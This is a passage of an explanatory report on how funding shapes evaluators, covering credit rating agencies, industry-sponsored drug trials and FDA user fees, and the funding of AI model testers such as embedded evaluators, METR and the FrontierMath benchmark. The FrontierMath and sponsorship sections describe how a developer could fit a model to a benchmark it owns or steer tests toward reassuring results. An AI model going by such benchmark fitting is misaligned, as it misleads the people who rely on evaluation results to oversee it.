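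Suppose also that half of all assets are good and that each agency passes a good asset with probability 0.8. If every issuer goes to one agency, 80% of the assets with a published pass are good. If every issuer goes to all three and publishes its best result, almost all the good assets get a pass, but so do nearly half of the bad ones, and only 67% of the assets with a pass are good. An investor who knew that only one of the three agencies had passed an asset should put the chance that it is good at 20%.

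Issuers gain from shopping for ratings only if the agencies disagree. If all three made the same mistakes, asking the second and third would gain the issuer nothing. If each independently passed a bad asset 1% of the time, asking all three would raise the issuer's chance of a pass to only about 3%. Skreta and Veldkamp used this reasoning in 2009 to explain why ratings became inflated so long after issuers began to pay for them. Issuers could always shop, but they gained little from it until assets became complex enough for honest raters to disagree.

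This is the purest case of distortion without wrongdoing, because no analyst shades a judgement and each agency's error rate is the same as it would be if nobody shopped. An investigator could read every email at all three agencies and find nothing wrong, since the bias comes from the issuer's choice of which result to publish. The agencies favour the issuer by letting it keep a bad result private, but they gave all their customers that right. One can still criticise an issuer for hiding two failures, but the rules before 2010 allowed it.

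### How much ratings changed

S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974 is a good test of whether it matters who pays. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave to the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings provide a baseline for other changes in the bond market. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to match them after the switch.

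The average rise in S&P's ratings was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate lowered issuers' interest costs by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, a pattern that is hard to explain as a general change of method. But the effect was modest, and the comparison with Moody's cannot rule out the possibility that S&P had been too strict before.

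Griffin and Tang found a much larger distortion in CDOs. Using data from one of the three big agencies on 916 deals from 1997 to 2007, they compared the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA with the share that would have been AAA under its own rating model. The agency's share was higher in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest for the deals that scored worst in the model. For the bottom fifth, the agency added 26.8 points to the model's 42.6%, while for the top fifth it added almost nothing.

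An adjustment may be justified, because a model can miss things such as an experienced manager or extra insurance, but neither of these explained the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, a result Griffin and Tang also reported in the published version of 2012. In their earlier draft, they found that until the end of March 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met the agency's own stated limit on default risk for that grade, and most met only the limit for AA. They estimate that without the adjustments and the looser limit, the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB.

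Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested whether shopping or inflation was to blame by comparing tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P with tranches that had only one AAA rating. If the agencies were honest and issuers were shopping, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. In a set of 2,790 CDOs, they defaulted more often.

They also had both agencies' assumptions for 716 deals. These differed widely, but the final ratings were usually identical. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upwards by about 7%. In the opposite situation, Moody's raised its own by 3.5%. Larger adjustments predicted later downgrades at both agencies. If the agencies had been adjusting because a competitor's figures reflected something their own models had missed, the adjusted ratings should have held up well.

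The CDO record therefore fits rating inflation better than pure shopping, although agencies feel pressure to inflate only because issuers can go to another agency. Shopping may matter more in other markets. Griffin and colleagues cite work by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann that found some evidence of shopping among corporate bonds near the line between investment grade and junk.

### Competition and reputation

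Regulators long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* by studying the growth of Fitch, the third big agency. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. They used this variation to test whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where Fitch had become a stronger rival.

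S&P's and Moody's ratings rose where Fitch grew, and matched bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Issuers shopping for the best rating cannot explain this, because S&P and Moody's rated practically every bond that Fitch did. Fitch also didn't seem to have grown in industries where default was harder to predict, since accounting figures predicted it as well there as elsewhere.

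The effect of competition on corporate ratings is still in dispute. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The dispute matters for proposals like *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), under which licensed private regulators would compete for AI companies' business.

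The agencies' main defence has been that inflating ratings would do too much damage to their reputation. According to an equity analyst whom Becker and Milbourn quote, S&P claimed in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues". In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a large enough *R* does keep an agency honest. But reputation is slow to discipline agencies, because defaults are rare and can come years after the rating. One default is also weak evidence that a rating was wrong, since a good rating doesn't rule out default. Competition can weaken the discipline further by reducing the future profits that an honest agency can expect. Becker and Milbourn think this may have happened to S&P and Moody's.

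The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model as less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies could rank risks, but not that their ratings were accurate, because AAA tranches could default less often than BBB ones and still default far more often than an AAA rating implied.

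The institute's claims about the alternatives are better supported. Investors who must hold highly rated bonds may also want generous ratings, because these let them buy riskier bonds that pay more. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Changing who pays may therefore replace one bias with another, especially while regulations depend on the ratings.

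### Evidence of misconduct

Some people inside the agencies knew their ratings were unreliable. In April 2007 an analyst worried that a rating model missed half of a deal's risk, and wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable CDO. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, told the commission that banks were willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal.

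S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that the company had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct, though limited, since the SEC had examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. Their own finding about the AAA limit is harder to attribute to careless talk, because the agency stated one standard and regularly applied a weaker one. The finding does not show who decided to apply the weaker standard or why.

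S&P later paid $1.5 billion and Moody's $864 million to settle claims over their pre-crisis mortgage ratings, according to a market report by the software vendor Sparkco. The claims were serious enough that both agencies settled, but no court had to decide whether they were true.

The real history is therefore a mixed case. The gain was mostly institutional, since the fees went to the agencies. But the advantage was more an action, a higher grade, than access, and at least some of the people involved knew what they were doing. Other analysts probably believed their models. Sharma blamed historical data and assumptions that had made the loss estimates far too low, and an honest analyst could have made the same mistake.

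### What changed after 2008

In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three big agencies that banks would pay for ratings of structured products before the agency did its analysis, whatever the result. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, because its fee no longer depends on giving a good one. But in practice a regular customer can still take its next deal to another agency.

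Paying agencies in advance does not stop ratings shopping either, since a bank can pay three agencies and publish only one rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore wanted agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer had paid for. They warned that an agency paid in advance might put less effort into its analysis, so somebody would have to check its methods. They also proposed requiring issuers to buy a rating from every major agency, which would remove the opportunity to shop.

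The SEC banned rating agencies from selling advice on the products they rated and required them to publish more about their past performance. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced annual SEC examinations and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. It also required rating agencies to report when certain former employees went to work for companies they had rated.

Congress came close to a more radical change. In 2010 the Senate voted for a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker under which a board supervised by the SEC would choose the agency for the first rating of each structured product. Issuers would still have paid, but an agency could no longer have won the work by being lenient, and an issuer could not have collected several opinions and published the most favorable. (Economists have since tested random assignment on auditors.) The main worry was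 that a rater with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well, a concern Bolton and colleagues also raised about advance payment.

The final Act left out the Senate's plan and required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a request for public comments in May 2011 and a report to Congress in December 2012. The SEC never set up the board.

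Issuers still choose and pay the big agencies. In 2012 the top three earned 94.7% of the revenue of all officially recognised agencies, slightly more than the year before. According to Sparkco, they still account for well over 90% of rating activity in major markets.

To limit how far an agency can depend on one customer, the SEC bars it from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its annual net revenue. This rule is older than most of the reforms, and the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* list several temporary exemptions from it, the first in February 2008. Regulators still enforce it. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones after a client had asked the agency for an unusually large number of ratings.

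## Industry money in medical research and drug regulation

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products, and in the United States they also fund most of the work of the regulator that reviews those trials. Both arrangements differ from a rating agency's fee. A company that funds a trial can influence what it measures, so the trial may never produce an unwelcome result to soften. The regulator charges applicants the same fee whether or not it approves their products.

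### How an honest trial can favour its sponsor

Suppose an existing painkiller helps 55% of patients, a new one helps 50%, and a placebo (a dummy pill) helps 30%. A trial comparing the new drug with a placebo will probably show that it works. A large enough trial comparing it with the existing drug would show that it is slightly worse. If the manufacturer pays only for the placebo trial, the researchers can run it perfectly and report it truthfully, and doctors who read it still won't learn that the older drug is better.

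Choices like this are common. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview that found most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. A placebo trial is often a sensible first step, particularly where no good treatment exists, so no single trial of this kind is suspicious. But a company has little reason to pay for a follow-up trial that compares its drug with a competitor's.

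Sponsors also influence which questions researchers study. Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of exercise, while 10% dealt with highly processed food. Exercise matters to health, and each project may have been sound.

The choice of outcome also matters, since a trial can measure something that changes quickly, such as blood pressure, and end before slower harms appear. A company can then leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, much as a bond issuer could keep a low rating private. Vedula and colleagues compared internal company documents about the drug gabapentin with the articles that followed, and found that the main outcome in 8 of 12 published trials differed from the one in the trial's plan. This goes further than choosing a convenient question and reporting the answer honestly, because it misleads readers about what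 the trial set out to test.

### What the Cochrane review measured

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed research on sponsorship and trial results for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They included 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The philosopher Sergio Sismondo puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000 in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

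The results are risk ratios, which divide how often something happened in the sponsored studies by how often it happened in the others. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Comparison | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
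| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of the independently funded trials favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this result and low for conclusions. The four papers on harms don't show whether sponsored and independent trials differ, because the confidence interval includes a large difference in either direction.

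The reviewers then examined whether sponsored trials were less rigorous. Sponsored trials did as well as the others on standard quality checks, which cover whether researchers assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments in advance, followed patients up properly, and reported all the outcomes they measured. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the industry's advantage. This makes sense if much of the bias comes from the design, since the painkiller trial against a placebo would pass every check.

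Part of the gap could have a more innocent explanation. By the time a company pays for a large trial, it has usually dropped the drugs that did badly in smaller ones, while a public funder may prefer to test treatments whose value is uncertain. The review's claim that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results is stronger than a comparison of existing trials can establish. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also fit their own data less well, which picking good drugs should not cause. This is the most direct evidence of slanted judgement, though only six papers examined it.

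### The NIH alcohol trial

A public funder can have the same bias if it needs the industry's money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research, and one of its institutes, the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), planned a trial of moderate drinking. About 7,800 people aged 50 or over at risk of heart disease would either have one drink a day or abstain, and researchers would count new cases of cardiovascular disease and diabetes.

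The trial was to cost about $100 million. The institute committed $20 million over ten years, and private donors pledged $67.7 million, according to BioCentury's *NIH ends funding for alcohol study* (2018). Healio (2018) lists the donors as Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. Their money went through a private foundation that supports NIH.

NIH ended its trial of moderate drinking in June 2018, after 105 people had joined. Begley and Joseph (2018) report in *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* that an NIH task force found officials had been in frequent contact with the alcohol industry since 2013, apparently to persuade it to fund the trial. In 2014 the scientists who proposed the study told alcohol executives that it was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". Some NIAAA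 staff hid key facts from their colleagues. They also dealt so closely with Kenneth Mukamal, who was later chosen to lead the trial, that other applicants had no fair chance.

The task force also criticised the trial for having too few participants and too short a follow-up, so that it "could show benefits while missing harms". It might have missed cancers, for example, because they can take many years to develop.

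This is a mixed case on Thompson's test. The gain was institutional, since the money was for research. The companies got early access to the people planning the trial, and the planners had a reason to choose a design that donors would like. But an NIH review found that a few employees had broken the agency's rules on soliciting gifts, according to The Hospitalist. The task force also thought the slant towards a health benefit looked intentional.

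If NIH had allowed its staff to solicit donations openly, most of the misconduct would have disappeared, but the staff would still have had an incentive to design a trial that appealed to drinks companies. Their institute had $20 million for a $100 million trial, so it needed other funders, and drinks companies were unlikely to pay for a trial that seemed designed to find cancers. *The emperor has no clothes*, a summary of a research programme on the alcohol industry, similarly concludes that seeking company money biased the trial.

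There were no results, so nobody can say how far they would have been wrong. Evidence from other alcohol research is uneven. *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (McCambridge and Hartwell, 2014) examined studies that followed drinkers and non-drinkers over time. It found no sign of a funding effect for heart disease or for deaths from all causes, but it did find one for stroke. Studies with possible industry funding found that alcohol reduced the risk of stroke (a ratio of 0.88), while the others found no clear effect (1.07). The alcohol research programme reports a starker pattern in reviews of the evidence on heart disease. All the reviews whose authors had industry funding connections reported benefits from low-dose drinking, while findings elsewhere were mixed.

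### How drug user fees work

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. Before 1992 it had too few reviewers and a long backlog of applications. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees and spend the money on reviewing drugs. In return, the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide.

In fiscal year 2027, the FDA charges drug makers $4,600,753 for an application that includes clinical data and $416,857 a year for each approved product, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The agency aims to raise a fifth of the money from applications and the rest from the annual charge. Because the law fixes a revenue target and the FDA sets rates to reach it, approving one more drug adds little to the agency's income. The fees go into a common pool, according to the FDA's *Financial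 Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, so a company is not paying for its own review.

Industry fees now pay for most of the FDA's drug review programme. At the agency's *Public Meeting on Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), FDA official Andrew Kish said that fees covered 7% of the programme at the start and now cover 78%. In the 2025 financial year, the programme spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million of public money, so fees covered 77%. Fees make up about 73% of the FDA's whole human drugs budget for 2026, which also includes generic drugs, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Public money for that budget was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2021, while fee income was 39% higher.

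As a safeguard, Congress lets the FDA spend the fees only if it also spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 that minimum was $288 million. The minimum prevents Congress from withdrawing its money altogether, but it doesn't rise with the number of applications, so companies have paid for most of the growth in review spending.

The best-known targets commit the FDA to deciding 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. No law requires it to meet them, but it usually does. It met all ten of its review goals for applications and other submissions received in the 2024 financial year, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

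The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the goals with the industry. It publishes minutes and consults patient groups and others in separate meetings. The latest proposed agreement, for 2028 to 2032, came out in August 2026 and must reach Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). It keeps the existing review timelines, as the biotechnology trade association BIO points out in *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026). If Congress lets the current law lapse on 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its power to collect the fees.

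BIO's representative at the 2025 meeting, Annetta Beauregard, said twice that fees are "never tied to review outcomes". This is right for individual applications. The fee is due when the company applies, and about a quarter of priority applications and a third of standard ones filed in 2024 did not win approval in the first round. A drug company also has no alternative to the FDA, so it cannot threaten to go elsewhere as banks did with rating agencies. The FDA instead depends on the industry as a whole, and the industry influences the terms on which the fee program is renewed, including how fast the agency must work.

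### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether this speed led to safety problems in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have serious safety problems later, meaning that the FDA added a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, or the drug left the market.

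The FDA disputed the data, and Daniel Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings. He added that "a whole bunch" were missing from the FDA's own records. The study originally found problems with 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of other drugs. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The gap is still large, but it is based on roughly 13 troubled drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

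It is also hard to know how much of the gap the deadline caused. Drugs with awkward data take longer to review, so their approvals are more likely to fall near the deadline, and they may be more likely to cause problems whenever the FDA approves them. The FDA can also meet the deadline by rejecting a drug, so the deadline would lead to unsafe approvals only if reviewers who run out of time tend to approve. They might, if a rejection requires more justification or brings more complaints, but the safety figures alone don't show that they do.

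The benefits of speed are easier to see. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The drug industry's representative said at the 2025 meeting that, before the fees, other countries were the first to approve more than 70% of medicines. In 2024 the FDA's main drug centre approved 50 new drugs, 34 of them before any other country did.

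*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, estimated that faster access under the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons had taken at most about 56,000. This doesn't contradict Carpenter's finding, because a deadline can do more good than harm overall and still make approvals in the last few weeks before it riskier. It also doesn't show that the money had to come from companies, since Congress could have paid for the same reviewers and set the same deadlines.

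### Whether drug policy is institutionally corrupt

Light, Lexchin and Darrow argued in 2013 that it is, in *Institutional Corruption of Pharmaceuticals and the Myth of Safe and Effective Drugs*. Their article belongs to a symposium introduced by *Institutional Corruption and the Pharmaceutical Policy* (2013). They argue that the industry has corrupted medicine through its influence over which drugs exist, how researchers test them and what doctors come to believe about them. User fees made drug companies the FDA's main clients, in their view, and the shorter reviews that companies demanded led to more hospital admissions and deaths. They want public money to pay for everything the FDA does, and trial sponsors to give up control over how researchers run, analyse and publish trials. (Experiments with pooled research funds and with disclosure bear on that second proposal.)

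The claim about deaths is the weakest part of this argument. Harm from medicines also depends on how many people take them and how carefully doctors prescribe, so a rise in harm does not prove that faster reviews caused it. AIDS activists, as well as companies, pushed for speed. They protested against slow reviews in the 1980s because patients were dying without treatment. Protecting health therefore gives a regulator a reason to decide quickly, even without pressure from companies.

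The argument also groups together institutions with different duties. A company that develops a profitable drug with little new benefit is doing what companies normally do, and on Newhouse's view it has no public purpose to betray. The FDA does have a public purpose, and so does a university hospital that tells patients its trial will advance medicine.

Company sponsorship of university research fits most of Thompson's test. The gain is institutional because the grant pays for the university's research. In return, the company gets a say in the study's design, which is more than access but less than a promised result. The connection between the two is a tendency for sponsored studies to favor the sponsor's product, which the Cochrane review has measured, though companies may sponsor better drugs. When the company runs the trial itself, there is no independent body to corrupt at that stage.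 Sismondo's term "epistemic corruption" fits that case better. It applies when a system of knowledge stops providing the trustworthy knowledge that people expect from it, which can happen even if no single trial is false.

The FDA meets the first part of the test even more clearly, since it could not do its present work without the fees. The companies' advantage is mostly access, through a seat at the negotiations, though the resulting deadlines are actions. The third part is in doubt. The fees create a structural risk, and Carpenter's corrected figures suggest a distortion but don't establish that the fees caused it. Some reviewers later take jobs in the industry, which is a separate source of influence. Lessig's idea of dependence fits the accounts well, but Congress chose this dependence and has renewed it six times, so it is hard to call it a departure from what the agency's founders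 wanted.

### Testing a product that only its maker can supply

Sponsorship bias could affect AI testing in much the same way, because someone has to choose the question, comparator and outcome for every test. A developer might agree to tests of hacking but not of persuasion, compare its new model with a weak older one, or publish only the reassuring results. The evaluators could still run their tests faultlessly, and a reviewer using a checklist of good testing practice would find nothing wrong.

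The same bias would be harder to detect in AI research, though. Lundh and colleagues could measure it in medicine because thousands of trials had other sponsors. Once a drug is on sale, independent researchers can usually obtain it and compare it with a rival's product, even if its maker objects. They can do the same with an AI model that anyone can download. With a closed model, they can test only the version the developer offers, usually with its safeguards on, and the developer can change or withdraw that version.

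The FDA is less comparable to the AI testing institutes. It relies on companies for money but can keep their products off the market, so they have to show it their data. The British and American institutes are publicly funded but have no such power, and they need companies' permission to test. Ending industry fees would remove the FDA's main dependence on companies, but it would not reduce the institutes' dependence on them for access.

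AI institutes also face a different kind of time pressure. A drug normally stays off the market until the FDA decides, even if the agency misses its deadline, but a developer can release a model while an AI institute is still testing it. Carpenter could follow the same drugs for years and count the warnings, but a developer may replace a model within months, which leaves much less time to find out what a hurried test missed.

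## Who pays for the testing of AI models

AI companies support the people who test their models. They pay some evaluators a fee and give others free use of their models. They also commission benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models, and contribute to research funds and charities. Even the taxpayer-funded UK AISI runs a research fund that accepts contributions from companies.

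### Evaluators hired by the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture to examine its models from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will test models and their safeguards, try to provoke bad behaviour, and assess whether models pursue their intended goals. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year each, more than double UK AISI's core budget.

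Anthropic said that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay Accenture itself, although Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture probably meets this standard, since its annual revenue is about $70 billion and even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of that.

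Evaluators have asked for more than this. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, came out on the same day as the Accenture deal. One of its conditions is that an evaluator have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture has such business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint group to sell services based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

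This matters more than the evaluation fee. If Accenture found a fault serious enough to put customers off Claude, it would damage its own consulting business, even if Anthropic took the news well. On the other hand, clients might blame Accenture for installing an unsafe model, which gives it a reason to look hard for faults. The work is too new for anyone to know which incentive is stronger. (Several signatories run evaluators that could compete with Accenture, so they also have a commercial interest in keeping large consultancies out.)

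Developers also usually decide what a paid evaluator looks at. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is reasonable engineering advice, but it lets the developer judge which signals are meaningful.

### An evaluator that refuses company money

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Apart from donations, it has a small income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a less strict policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, under which METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up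 less than half of its funding.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". Developers charge customers by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model reads and writes, and long tests use many of them. If an evaluator ran 200 tasks ten times each at $20 a run, testing one model would cost $40,000. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies provided it for general research even when METR was not evaluating a particular model.

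METR could replace the free tokens for models already on sale by raising more money and paying the normal price. It therefore depends less on those tokens than on access to unreleased models, which no donor can buy.

METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. But Barnes wrote that fundraising limits how many people METR can recruit, especially as pay at AI companies soars. Because METR turns down funding from these companies, it has to use donations to compete with them for staff.

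### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, released it in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems for it and kept them unpublished so that a model could not have seen the answers during training. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of math problems developed by Epoch AI. Epoch revised its paper on FrontierMath the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Until then, the public and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark.

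After a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to this in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI as the funder until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then said OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to most of them. OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the material, but only verbally. As a check, Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

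A developer that saw the answers could benefit from them without cheating in the ordinary sense. For example, it might try several training methods and keep the one that did best on FrontierMath. The final model would then be partly fitted to the benchmark, even though nobody had trained it on the problems.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that score is not directly comparable with the 25% from OpenAI's own test, which used an earlier version of the model, an earlier set of problems and possibly more computing power. Epoch got better evidence in early 2026, when it ran a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, on the benchmark's hardest tier. The model did no worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked than on the others.

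The secrecy did more harm than anything known about the scores. If readers in December 2024 had known that OpenAI owned the test, they could have treated the 25% score with caution until someone else confirmed it. The confidentiality clause kept them from knowing, and Epoch had agreed to it so that it could build a benchmark it might not otherwise have been able to afford.

### Company money in public and charitable programmes

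UK AISI's Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers who study how to keep advanced AI systems under control. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million and Microsoft joined, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI said its money would pay for more projects from the existing selection process and would not affect which ones were chosen.

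These grants pay for research, not for tests of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but the institute that runs the fund also tests those models before release. If company money became a large part of its research budget, its managers would have one more reason to stay on good terms with the companies. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of one grant programme, which is far from a large part of that budget.

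A company keeps more control when it runs the grant programme itself. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, the company received more than 1,000 applications and its own experts reviewed them. A commentary published by UC Riverside (2025) called this "grantwashing", meaning that a company pays a little for research that cannot succeed because the company withholds the necessary information. The charge is hard to assess without knowing what data the researchers received, but the complaint about information is more serious than the one about money, because a generous grant would have the same defect if researchers could not see how people in distress use the product.

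Child-safety testing has a similar mix of funders. The Youth AI Safety Institute, launched in 2026 by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, sets standards for AI products that children use and tests the products against them. CNN reported that it would start with $20 million a year. Its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, along with family foundations and wealthy individuals. The institute discloses that some of its funders make products it tests, but says that funders have no say in its standards or evaluations.

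Common Sense Media's ratings do not seem to simply favour its funders. Tech Policy Press lists ChatGPT-5 as "high risk", the same label as Google's Gemini product for schools, though Google is not among the named funders. Anthropic's Claude got "moderate risk" and xAI's Grok "unacceptable risk". Four products are too few to show a pattern, even though the mildest of these ratings went to a funder and the harshest to a company that gave nothing. Grok had also recently produced sexualised images of women and children, which would explain its rating regardless of who funded the work.

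The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI and holds most of its wealth in the company's shares. Its stake was about 26% when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If a bad safety rating reduced OpenAI's value, the foundation would have less money to give away, including to the institute that issued the rating.

Other donors have wealth from AI companies but do not control them. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR's ban on gifts from company employees, as worded, does not cover investors. Such donors do not necessarily want reassuring results. Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, and a donor with those views might prefer an alarming report to a mild one. That preference could also bias research, in a direction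 that critics of industry funding seldom look for.

### How each arrangement does on the three-part test

In all these arrangements the gain is institutional, because the money or free computing supports the tester's work. The arrangements differ in what the payer gets and how that is connected to the gain.

| Arrangement | What the payer gets | Connection between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Paid evaluation, such as Accenture's | The choice of evaluator and much of the say over scope | Strong if the developer decides on renewal; stronger if the evaluator also sells the developer's product |
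| Free tokens, as at METR | Goodwill and regular contact | Weak for public models, because the evaluator could pay |
| Commissioned benchmark, such as FrontierMath | Ownership of the problems and sight of most solutions | Strong while the funding was secret; weaker once Epoch disclosed it and withheld solutions |
| State research fund, such as the Alignment Project | Public association with the institute | Indirect, through the institute's separate work testing the funders' models |
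| Company gifts to a child-safety tester | Association with a trusted name | Moderate, since the tester will want the gifts to continue |
| Philanthropy from AI shares | Influence over which questions get money | Depends on whether the donor controls a company under test |

FrontierMath fits Thompson's definition best, although OpenAI received something closer to property than to access. To judge a test's results, readers need to know who paid for it, so the secrecy clause weakened a legitimate procedure. This could happen without either side intending harm. A paid evaluation tends to weaken the procedure only if the developer can punish the evaluator for an unwelcome finding. A contract that guaranteed several years of work regardless of the findings would remove much of that risk.

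### The White House accord and the comparison with credit ratings

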